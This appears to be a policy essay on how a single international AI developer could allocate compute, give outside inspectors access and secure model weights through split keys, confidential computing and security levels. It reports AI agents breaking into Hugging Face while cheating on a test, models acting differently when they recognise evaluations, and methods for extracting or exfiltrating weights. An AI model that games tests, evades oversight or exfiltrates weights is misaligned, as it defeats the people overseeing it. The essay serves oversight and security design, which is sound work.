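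The 100 units in reserve would help most in a local emergency. If an epidemic broke out in B alone, giving B the whole reserve would raise its capacity from 180 units to 280. In a pandemic that hit all three states, dividing the reserve by the usual formula would give each of them only 11% more. Members would therefore have to agree in advance which work to stop first in a pandemic, so that forecasting infections takes priority over writing advertisements.

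Someone must also be able to release the reserve quickly. In a crisis, EuroHPC's governing board can grant a small percentage of computing time without an open call, according to ENCCS. A sole developer could give an official the same power for a few weeks at a time. Between emergencies, the developer could use the reserved chips for training experiments that it can interrupt.

### Does a quota make the model safer?

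A quota limits how many copies of the model one user can run at the same time, and some dangerous projects need a great many copies. A state might want thousands of automated researchers to help it build a forbidden model, or it might want to attack thousands of networks at once or read every message its citizens send. If a state could use 1,000 chips and each could run 20 copies, it could run at most 20,000 copies, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of automated workers that Bengio expects from a full set of training chips.

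A quota in accelerator-hours is better for the ministry than one in tokens, but it is a weaker safety limit. If the model becomes twice as efficient, an accelerator-hour quota allows 40,000 copies on the same chips, while a token quota keeps total output the same. A yearly quota in either unit is weak if the user can save it up, because a state that used its whole allowance in one week could run 52 times its average number of copies. The developer would have to cap use at any one moment, count related firms or cooperating states together, and apply the cap after any resale.

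Limiting a state's quota does little to prevent harmful acts that need little computation. Suppose a state may use a billion tokens a day, and finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it takes a million. Cutting the quota by 99% would stop nearly all the hospital work but still leave enough for ten exploits a day. Answering a dangerous question about biology might take only a few thousand tokens. The restrictions on capabilities have to prevent these harms, so a small quota is not a reason to relax them.

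### What could the public afford?

A national quota is of little use to a student who can't pay for access. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025 a year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. They used an income of $1,145, the World Bank's upper limit for a low-income country. The $240 subscription is 21% of that, and would be 40% in a country where the average is $600.

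At the time, subscribers paid the same price everywhere. In August 2025 OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan with lower limits, in India for 399 rupees a month, then just under $5. A year's subscription at $5 a month would cost about 5% of an annual income of $1,145. This is a large improvement, but still a lot for a student whose family earns less than the average.

Dennis and colleagues described two main ways to lower the price for particular users: public subsidies and differential pricing (charging less in poorer places). Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business already vary prices by country because it is profitable. Dennis and colleagues doubted that AI companies would cut prices much further, since some were operating at a loss and may already have been charging too little to attract users. They also pointed out that people in rich countries could use a virtual private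 network (VPN) to pose as customers in poor ones.

A sole developer could check accounts against a local phone number or bank card, though some of the poorest users have neither. If foreigners still got in, country C's quota would limit how much cheap access the developer could lose to them, but they would be using capacity meant for people in C.

Because its customers can't switch to another supplier, a sole developer could also use differential pricing to charge each country the most it would pay, and present this as fair. Intelsat's rule of equal rates for everyone would prevent that, but it would also rule out a discount for C. The simplest solution may be to keep one published price and give poorer members money or free capacity.

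Governments have subsidised such things before. Besides Gavi's vaccines, Dennis and colleagues mention American export finance for AI, which came to only about $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023. Governments often subsidise exports to win customers for their own companies. With only one developer, that motive would be weaker, and rich members' main reason to pay would be to keep poor members in the agreement.

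It would also cost much more than $8 million. Curl estimates that an international body for sharing AI's benefits would need between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic alone spends nearly $5 billion a year serving paying customers, so a body that served most of the world could easily need more than $10 billion. Prices may not fall enough to make up the difference. Dennis and colleagues warn that further cuts in the price per token may depend on a competitive market, and a monopoly would end competition at the frontier.

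### Electricity, connections and skills

About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues. Around 90% of people in Europe and the Americas use the internet, but in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37% did in 2023. One study they cite found that 47% of the region's urban residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Women there were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

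Suppose that, in the earlier example, 90% of people in A and 37% of people in C are online. The half-and-half rule would then give A 1.5 units for every million people online and C 1.42, which is almost as much. But 378 million people in C have no connection, and doubling C's quota would do nothing for them directly. They might still benefit if a nurse at the local clinic could use the model, but the clinic would need a connection and reliable electricity. As long as the model runs on the developer's machines abroad, C has to power only phones, computers and network equipment. A data centre in C would need far more electricity.

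Skills are harder to supply from abroad. Somebody has to connect the model to the hospital's records, test it in the languages that patients speak and notice when it makes mistakes. Most leading models work best in English, so this testing matters more in C than in A. People who can do the work often leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India had stayed there as of 2022. Chip time and trained people each have limited value without the other.

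Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with basic digital infrastructure and with applications for health, education and farming, because these carry little risk. A sole developer could fund some of this by letting states take part of their quotas as money. If C took 100 of its 315 units this way, it would have $1 billion a year for power, networks and training, and its remaining 215 units would still exceed the 115 it can use now. The developer would need to buy fewer chips. C should have the right to take the units back later, because new connections and trained staff would increase its demand.

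## What access do outside researchers and inspectors need?

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did worse on jailbreak tests than on some others. Each company knew how to build such models, had its own for comparison and had a commercial interest in finding the other's faults.

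If a sole developer's model began to hide mistakes from users, nobody outside could compare it with a rival's model to check whether all models of that ability do the same or whether something had gone wrong in this one's training. Member states might not look very hard for problems, since they would share in the profits and would prefer to hear that the model is safe. Outside researchers and inspectors would have to check the model with whatever access the treaty gave them.

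Researchers need access that lets them answer a particular question, while inspectors must also be able to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

### What researchers use, and what they go without

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what access safety researchers need. They collected 66 papers published since 2020, of which 30 came from AI developers and safety research companies and 36 cited those 30. They recorded how each research team accessed the models it studied, then interviewed 12 researchers.

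| Research area | All papers | Own organisation's model | Open model | API | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 37 company papers, 26 used only the company's own models. Only one of the 18 academic papers involved that kind of inside access. The search started from companies' publications, so it probably exaggerates how common inside access is. It also misses projects that researchers gave up for lack of access. But seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they pursued.

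The access researchers need varies with the work:

- Evaluation, which measures what a model can do and how safely it behaves, mostly needs a large number of answers, and preferably fine-tuning.
- Alignment research depends on fine-tuning and on families of related models that differ in size or training.
- Robustness research, on how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs, also uses fine-tuning, along with output probabilities and gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the result.
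- Interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, needs the most. Researchers have to read and change the weights and the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a request.

Most of this work also needs basic facts about the model. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a training method that uses human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way.

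They recommend minimally sufficient access, which means giving each project only the access it needs. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether medical advice changes with the patient's nationality needs only the model's answers. More trusted researchers could get more sensitive access, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and a board independent of the developer's own research would decide case by case.

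This rule is sensible for researchers but a poor one for inspectors, who can't show that they need a document they don't know exists. The treaty could instead let inspectors see everything relevant to safety unless the developer shows that a particular item is too dangerous to share.

### From answers to the developer's premises

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which shows only inputs and outputs, from white-box access to the model's full internal workings, with grey-box access in between. It groups fine-tuning with the white-box techniques, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. Because papers define these labels differently, a treaty would do better to list the permitted operations than to rely on the labels.

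With black-box access, a tester can show that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The main risk is that someone collects enough answers to distill the model.

Output probabilities can show how close a model came to giving an answer that it didn't give. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose the chance that it starts to comply with a dangerous request, instead of refusing, is 1 in 10,000. A tester who sends the request 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing this, but in ten million such requests it would happen about 1,000 times. If the API returns the probability of the token that begins compliance, and not only those of the few most likely tokens, the tester can read this probability from a single request. But each answer then contains more information about the model, which makes the model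 easier to copy. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind discussed attacks that steal part of a commercial language model.

Fine-tuning can reveal whether a model that refuses a request is able to fulfil it. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, for example, a tester can retrain it on a few examples of compliance and ask again. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The test therefore produces a less safe version of the model, which the developer must keep on its own servers and delete afterwards.

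Testers can use a model's activations to look for information about a user that its answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Black-box testers can show only that the model doesn't seem to do this in the conversations they collect. With the activations, testers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no probe can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to those views, though the information could still be there in a form the probes can't detect.

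The risk is that detailed internal data can reveal the weights. In a simplified layer that multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*, the output is

*y* = *Wx*.

Someone who records *x* and *y* for as many independent inputs as *x* has entries can make the records the columns of two matrices, *X* and *Y*, and calculate *W* = *YX*⁻¹. The developer can reduce this danger by training the probe in-house and returning only its accuracy. Casper and colleagues also describe giving auditors a mock model to develop their tests on, after which the developer runs the tests on the real model.

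Inspectors working on the developer's premises can investigate how the model came to behave as it does. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. To investigate such an incident, inspectors need training records, earlier versions of the model, internal messages and conversations with staff.

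Inspectors also learn how to build the model, and they can take that knowledge home even if the weights stay secure. Casper and colleagues think that auditors may pose less of this risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. A sole developer would have no legal competitors, but an inspector might return to a government that wants to break the ceiling.

### Are the model's answers enough for an audit?

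Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of requests can rule out a failure in a system whose workings the auditor can't see. Testers tend to send requests that people would think of, so they are likely to miss the gibberish-like attacks that gradient-based algorithms find. Auditors who see only the answers also can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request, so an unsafe model behind a good filter can look safe. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

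Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that benefits from deeper access, though this doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong. But one argument for white-box access is weaker for today's models. The paper notes that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and then reused, so outsiders could get some of the benefit of white-box access without having it. Under a monopoly, all open models would be below the ceiling, and attacks developed on them might work less well on a much more capable model.

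*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access shows how the actual system behaves, works for any design and carries less risk. It also discusses when auditors need more. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that a lot of useful evaluation still needed only the model's answers, and one doubted that any interpretability method was ready to support confident claims about safety. Interpretability methods have since come into practical use, for example in the probe that screens requests to Anthropic's Fable.

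Later work mostly supports deeper access. *Expanding External Access* points out that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that rate limits may prevent testers from running enough trials. Reading the model's written reasoning can help testers tell a refusal from an inability. A more serious problem is that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research has studied this with OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, more black-box tests of the same kind won't help.

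Deep access is of limited use without enough time and people. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even careful tests may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

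### Legal powers and voluntary tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often limited to an API and depends on the developer's discretion. The EU has gone furthest in giving officials a right to more access. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to hand over documents and other information about a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the company complies when that information is not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

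The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, covers outside evaluators as well as officials. Signatories agree to give evaluators adequate access, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who test and publish responsibly. But the company chooses the evaluators and decides what form of access is appropriate, such as an API or a visit to its premises. It can also skip outside evaluation before release if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched and found no qualified evaluator.

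Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, sometimes before release, by agreement with the companies. This has given it considerable expertise and access that most academics lack, but it has no statutory power to demand a model or more time with one. It qualified its results for Fable 5 because the testing period was short.

None of these arrangements would automatically apply to an international developer. Chatham House, discussing proposals for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, notes that CERN's founding convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation. Chatham House sees these as protection from political pressure, but they could also protect a developer from regulators. The founding treaty would therefore need its own version of Article 92. Fines would achieve little, because the member states would be fining a body they own. A better penalty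 might be an automatic ban on releasing any model that inspectors have not been able to examine.

### What happened to the promise of embedded evaluators?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". By late November both companies had begun to act, but OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise and Anthropic's terms were not settled.

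Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had called for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

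Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

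On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
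| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during training, transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examine model internals to monitor and debug training | Called "deep access", with few details | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

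This is much more than black-box access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

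The assessors won some useful terms. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its findings, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

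Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though OpenAI disputed their account. Staff at a sole developer would need legal protection for speaking to inspectors, because they could not leave to work on frontier models at another company, as OpenAI's researchers can.

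### A precedent from social media

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data held by the largest online platforms and search engines. For data that is not public, they apply to a national regulator instead of the platform. The regulator in the country where the platform is established checks that applicants

- belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests;
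- disclose who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure;
- need this data to study a systemic risk in the EU or measures against one;
- will publish their results free of charge.

The regulator then sends the platform a request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create significant risks to security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it asks, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

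The EU adopted the Act in 2022, but this route opened only in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Enforcement through 2025 concerned a simpler right to study public data. That October the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. A legal right evidently does not make a reluctant company cooperate quickly. To avoid a similar delay, a treaty for a sole developer should include the detailed procedure from the start and require a working research service before the first model is released.

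The developer should also have fewer grounds than a platform for refusing access. Trade secrets protect a platform from competitors, but a sole developer would have no lawful competitor at the frontier. It would still have good reason to withhold information that could help someone build a forbidden model or carry out an attack, but not to withhold information just because it would be embarrassing or reduce licensing income.

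### Who selects, who pays and who can block a report?

An evaluator is not independent if the developer can choose a friendlier one next time. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are fair, but under a monopoly an inspection office outside the developer should do them. The developer could object to a person only by giving evidence to a separate panel, which would have to decide by a deadline. The office should appoint several teams and publish their disagreements, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one mistaken or timid team.

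The developer also should not control an evaluator's income. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator must then raise money elsewhere. A treaty could instead reserve, say, 1% of the developer's budget for inspection and fix that share for five years. With an annual budget of $10 billion, this would provide $100 million a year, enough for 200 people at $500,000 each, including their computing costs. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 expert inspectors from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues.

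The developer will sometimes be right to ask for a delay in publication, for instance while it repairs a weakness that others could exploit. It should be able to delay the details for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, but not the fact that the model failed a test. An independent panel would decide whether the developer could withhold details for longer, and the report would then state what kind of evidence was missing and how this affected the conclusions.

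The ban on publishing results about internal models would be particularly harmful under a monopoly, because a sole developer might use its most capable model internally for years while the public learned nothing about it. Inspectors should be able to publish their main findings about internal models too. A cleared committee that includes states without a large stake in the developer could read the full report.

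### Researchers from poorer or distrusted states

Permission to test a model is little use to a university that can't pay for the requests. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that even an academic laboratory with the access it needed could find it expensive to use the API enough to get statistically significant results. A sole developer could set aside computing time for outside research and give part of it to institutions in poorer countries. It should also pay for travel and training, because otherwise researchers from rich countries would fill most of the places on inspection teams. Researchers from poorer countries have their own questions to investigate, such as whether the safeguards work in languages that the developer's staff don't speak.

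Distrusted states are harder to include, and scientific bodies sometimes exclude them. Chatham House notes that CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. But a state that suspects the developer of serving its rivals has the most reason to want proof, and its own scientists are more likely to convince it than anyone else's.

Such a state could start by running black-box tests from home. For deeper questions, its researchers could write a test on a mock model and send it to the inspection office. The office would check the code for attempts to copy the model, run it on the real model and return limited results. The researchers would still have to trust that the office had used the right model, so a mixed team could watch the test. The team would include at least one scientist whom the distrusted state had chosen and the office had vetted individually.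 To stop one powerful member from excluding every scientist of a certain nationality, the treaty could require the independent panel to approve each refusal.

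## Should any state or firm ever receive the weights?

A state that receives the weights in readable form can run the model for as long as it has the hardware and needs nothing more from the developer, whereas an inspector who examines the model at the developer's site leaves without a copy. Some members will probably ask for the weights in return for giving up their own frontier models.

### Why the developer can't undo a transfer

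The developer can close an API account it gave to the wrong user, but it can't recall weights that someone may have copied. RAND, an American research institute, warned in a 2024 report that stolen weights would give an attacker an almost unlimited ability to abuse the model.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls for states to run AI models on infrastructure they control, but accepts that users can remove the safeguards of any model whose weights they hold.

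The developer might trust the government that signs the agreement, but a later government would inherit the weights, and thieves might steal them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves would lack companies' reputational, legal and commercial incentives to deploy models safely.

A transfer could also let a state get around the ceiling on training. The ceiling limits the number of operations in a training run, but a state that starts from a finished frontier model can make it more capable with a much smaller run. The treaty could count the original training towards the total, but inspectors would then have to prove where the model came from, which is much harder than detecting an enormous data centre.

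### Why states would want the weights anyway

A ministry that runs the model itself can keep using it if the developer cuts off its access. A developer's promise of continued access may not be a good enough substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although many European countries were American allies. If refusing to share weights likewise drove states to build their own frontier models, it would end the monopoly it was meant to protect.

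Holding the weights also lets a state keep its data in the country. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow the term "panopticon effect" from political scientists for the power to watch whatever passes through the hub of a network. A sole developer would have that power through its request logs, but a defence ministry with its own copy of the model could keep its requests out of them.

The strongest argument for sharing the weights is that it would make power less concentrated. If one body has the only copies, anyone who captures it has a model that nobody else can match. Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres after the project created AGI. The United States would gain much less from doing so if Japan and Germany could run the same model.

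Sharing the weights helps keep one state from dominating only if the other states have enough chips. A small country with the weights and a few hundred chips would hardly deter a country with a million. Wider distribution makes domination by one state less likely, but each new holder is another government that could use the model for repression or attack.

A firm has a weaker case for receiving the weights than a state. It has no country to defend, and the weights could pass to someone else if its owners sell it or its creditors take its assets in bankruptcy. The drug firm mainly wants to keep its chemistry secret and its service running, and it can get most of that from encrypted processing and a good contract.

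### Five ways to hold the weights

Most of these aims don't require a readable copy of the newest model. The table compares five arrangements, which a developer could also combine.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Can a host copy or alter it? | Can the developer stop it? | Most serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's sites only | Developer | There is no outside host | Yes | One government captures the developer |
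| Split custody | Developer, once enough key-holders agree | Not from the stored file | Yes, and so can a minority of key-holders | Someone seizes machines that are already running |
| Sealed hosting in national data centres | Developer's software on the host's soil | Only by breaking the hardware's protection | Yes, until the host breaks it | The host opens the machines in secret |
| Transfer of narrow or older models | Recipient | Yes | No | Later tools make the model dangerous |
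| Open publication | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | No | The same, with no limit on who benefits |

### How secure are the developer's own sites?

Keeping every copy of the weights at the developer's own sites leaves the fewest places to attack, but those sites have to withstand attacks by governments. Weight security is usually judged against RAND's 2024 report. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The report defines five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes as follows.

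| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that an organisation could put them in place within six to twelve months. In late 2025, Anthropic's security standard was aimed at roughly this level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the standard as covering criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes. Anthropic expected that it would later need protection against theft by states.

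SL5 is still a plan. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Forethought's draft treaty requires that nobody be able to steal the models, even with a state-level cyberattack, so it probably calls for at least SL4. The treaty doesn't mention spies or soldiers who enter the building.

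The SL5 draft would make serving the public difficult. It keeps systems with access to the weights inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections, and physically limits how much data can leave. This would suit a laboratory that uses its model internally, but a health ministry needs answers sent to its hospitals.

A thief could smuggle the weights out of a site by hiding them in the model's ordinary answers. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes. A site that sends out ten billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, transmits 40 gigabytes a day, so the weights would fit into 70 days of normal traffic. If the site's checks limited smuggled data to 1% of the traffic, the theft would take about 19 years. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes a scheme meant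 to slow covert theft in this way, so that it takes days or years instead of minutes or hours.

A sole developer could keep its newest model in an isolated laboratory and serve the public with less sensitive models, run at sites with weaker but still strict protection. This would reduce the risk of losing the best weights, but members would have to accept that the developer's own staff always had a better model than theirs.

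### Splitting the key among nine founders

The developer's most powerful member could take over even well-protected sites. Forethought therefore suggests, "if technically feasible", encrypting the weights and giving each of the nine founders a part. Six founders, or two thirds, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The simplest design would give several founders the whole encrypted file and divide only the key.

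Cryptographers call this threshold secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two holders should be able to recover it together. The developer chooses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*,

and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line, and therefore the key. A single point is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

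To require six holders, the developer uses a curve with five random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

The key is *s*, and the nine founders receive the values *f*(1) to *f*(9). Any six of them can work out the curve. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that five founders who pool their shares still learn nothing about *s*.

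Any four founders could block decryption, just as any four can block a major decision in the founders' vote. The four founders from the chip supply chain could therefore block it by themselves, while the United States and its four intelligence partners hold five shares, one too few to decrypt the weights. But the eight other founders could decrypt the weights and run the model without the United States if they had the encrypted file and enough chips. Split custody could therefore make an American takeover harder and also help the other founders continue after one.

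Splitting the key also protects the stored file from thieves. If each share had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of thieves getting at least six would be about one in 200 million. But if all nine founders stored their shares in the same faulty device, one flaw could expose them all. Losing four shares by accident would also leave the founders unable to read the weights, unless a backup existed.

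The main weakness is that the key-holders must let the machines decrypt the weights to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. Once six founders have approved a data centre, it can serve users for months without further approval. Forethought would place half the project's computing power in the United States, so an American takeover could capture machines that already had the decrypted model in memory.

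The founders could limit this danger by requiring machines to get fresh approval every week. But four founders could then stop the whole service within a week, and an attacker who could read the memory would need much less than a week. The founders' kill switches may help more in a takeover, since they could cut the machines off immediately. Split keys are better suited to backups and models that the developer has retired or not yet released.

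### Sealed machines in somebody else's building

With sealed hosting, the developer would run the model in a member's own data centre without letting the member read the weights. It relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program from the owner of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a current system:

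1. The processor creates a protected area whose memory it encrypts with a key that the host's software never has.
2. The AI chips start in a protected mode and encrypt their links to the processor and to each other.
3. For remote attestation, the processor and the chips produce signed reports on their hardware and software.
4. A remote party checks the reports, and the chips release the keys for the session only if they are valid.

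The developer could send the key to the weights after the same check and withhold it if the host changed the software, which would keep its safeguards in place. The ministry could encrypt its requests so that neither the data centre's staff nor, with suitable software, the developer could read them.

The protection is weak against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the traffic (SecurityWeek). According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs less than $1,000. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. SC Media reports that neither company plans to fix the problem.

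Some of the stolen keys sign attestation reports, and the researchers showed that these keys could also compromise Nvidia's protection for AI chips. A host with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass the developer's check. The developer would then send the decryption key for the weights to a machine that the host could read.

Manufacturers don't claim to prevent physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude them, and that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the processor's protected area, the kind of protection TEE.fail broke. Research papers often exclude them too. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to verify facts about AI models with this hardware, leaves out attacks that tap the memory or swap the chips. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator, but much less reasonable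 for a frontier model in a building that a foreign intelligence service can enter.

Better hardware could help protect the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Thiergart and colleagues want future chips to control their own memory and protect the parts where data has to be unencrypted, but they warn that such features take years to develop.

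The same weakness applies in reverse when the model runs at the developer's site, because the developer could physically attack its own machines to read a ministry's requests. Whichever party doesn't host the machines must therefore trust the one that does. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust but doesn't remove it.

### What OpenAI does abroad

OpenAI already uses something like sealed hosting. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) reports that G42, a firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, would pay for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle would operate the site.

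OpenAI has published short security terms for its foreign partnerships. It promises several layers of protection, including hardware-backed security and encryption, against cyberattack, physical attack, insiders and supply-chain tampering. Nobody may access its models or information systems without its direct approval. It will also review each new model before deployment, because some may be too risky for certain sites.

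These terms address the right dangers, but they don't set a security level, provide for an outside audit or specify what would happen if the host government seized the building. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer version, and no independent assessment appears to be public.

By August 2026, OpenAI was running models in the UAE, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. The service did not include the newer GPT-5.6 family, and some processing, such as authentication and analytics, could still leave the region. OpenAI may not have finished the rollout, but the UAE got older models and OpenAI kept control.

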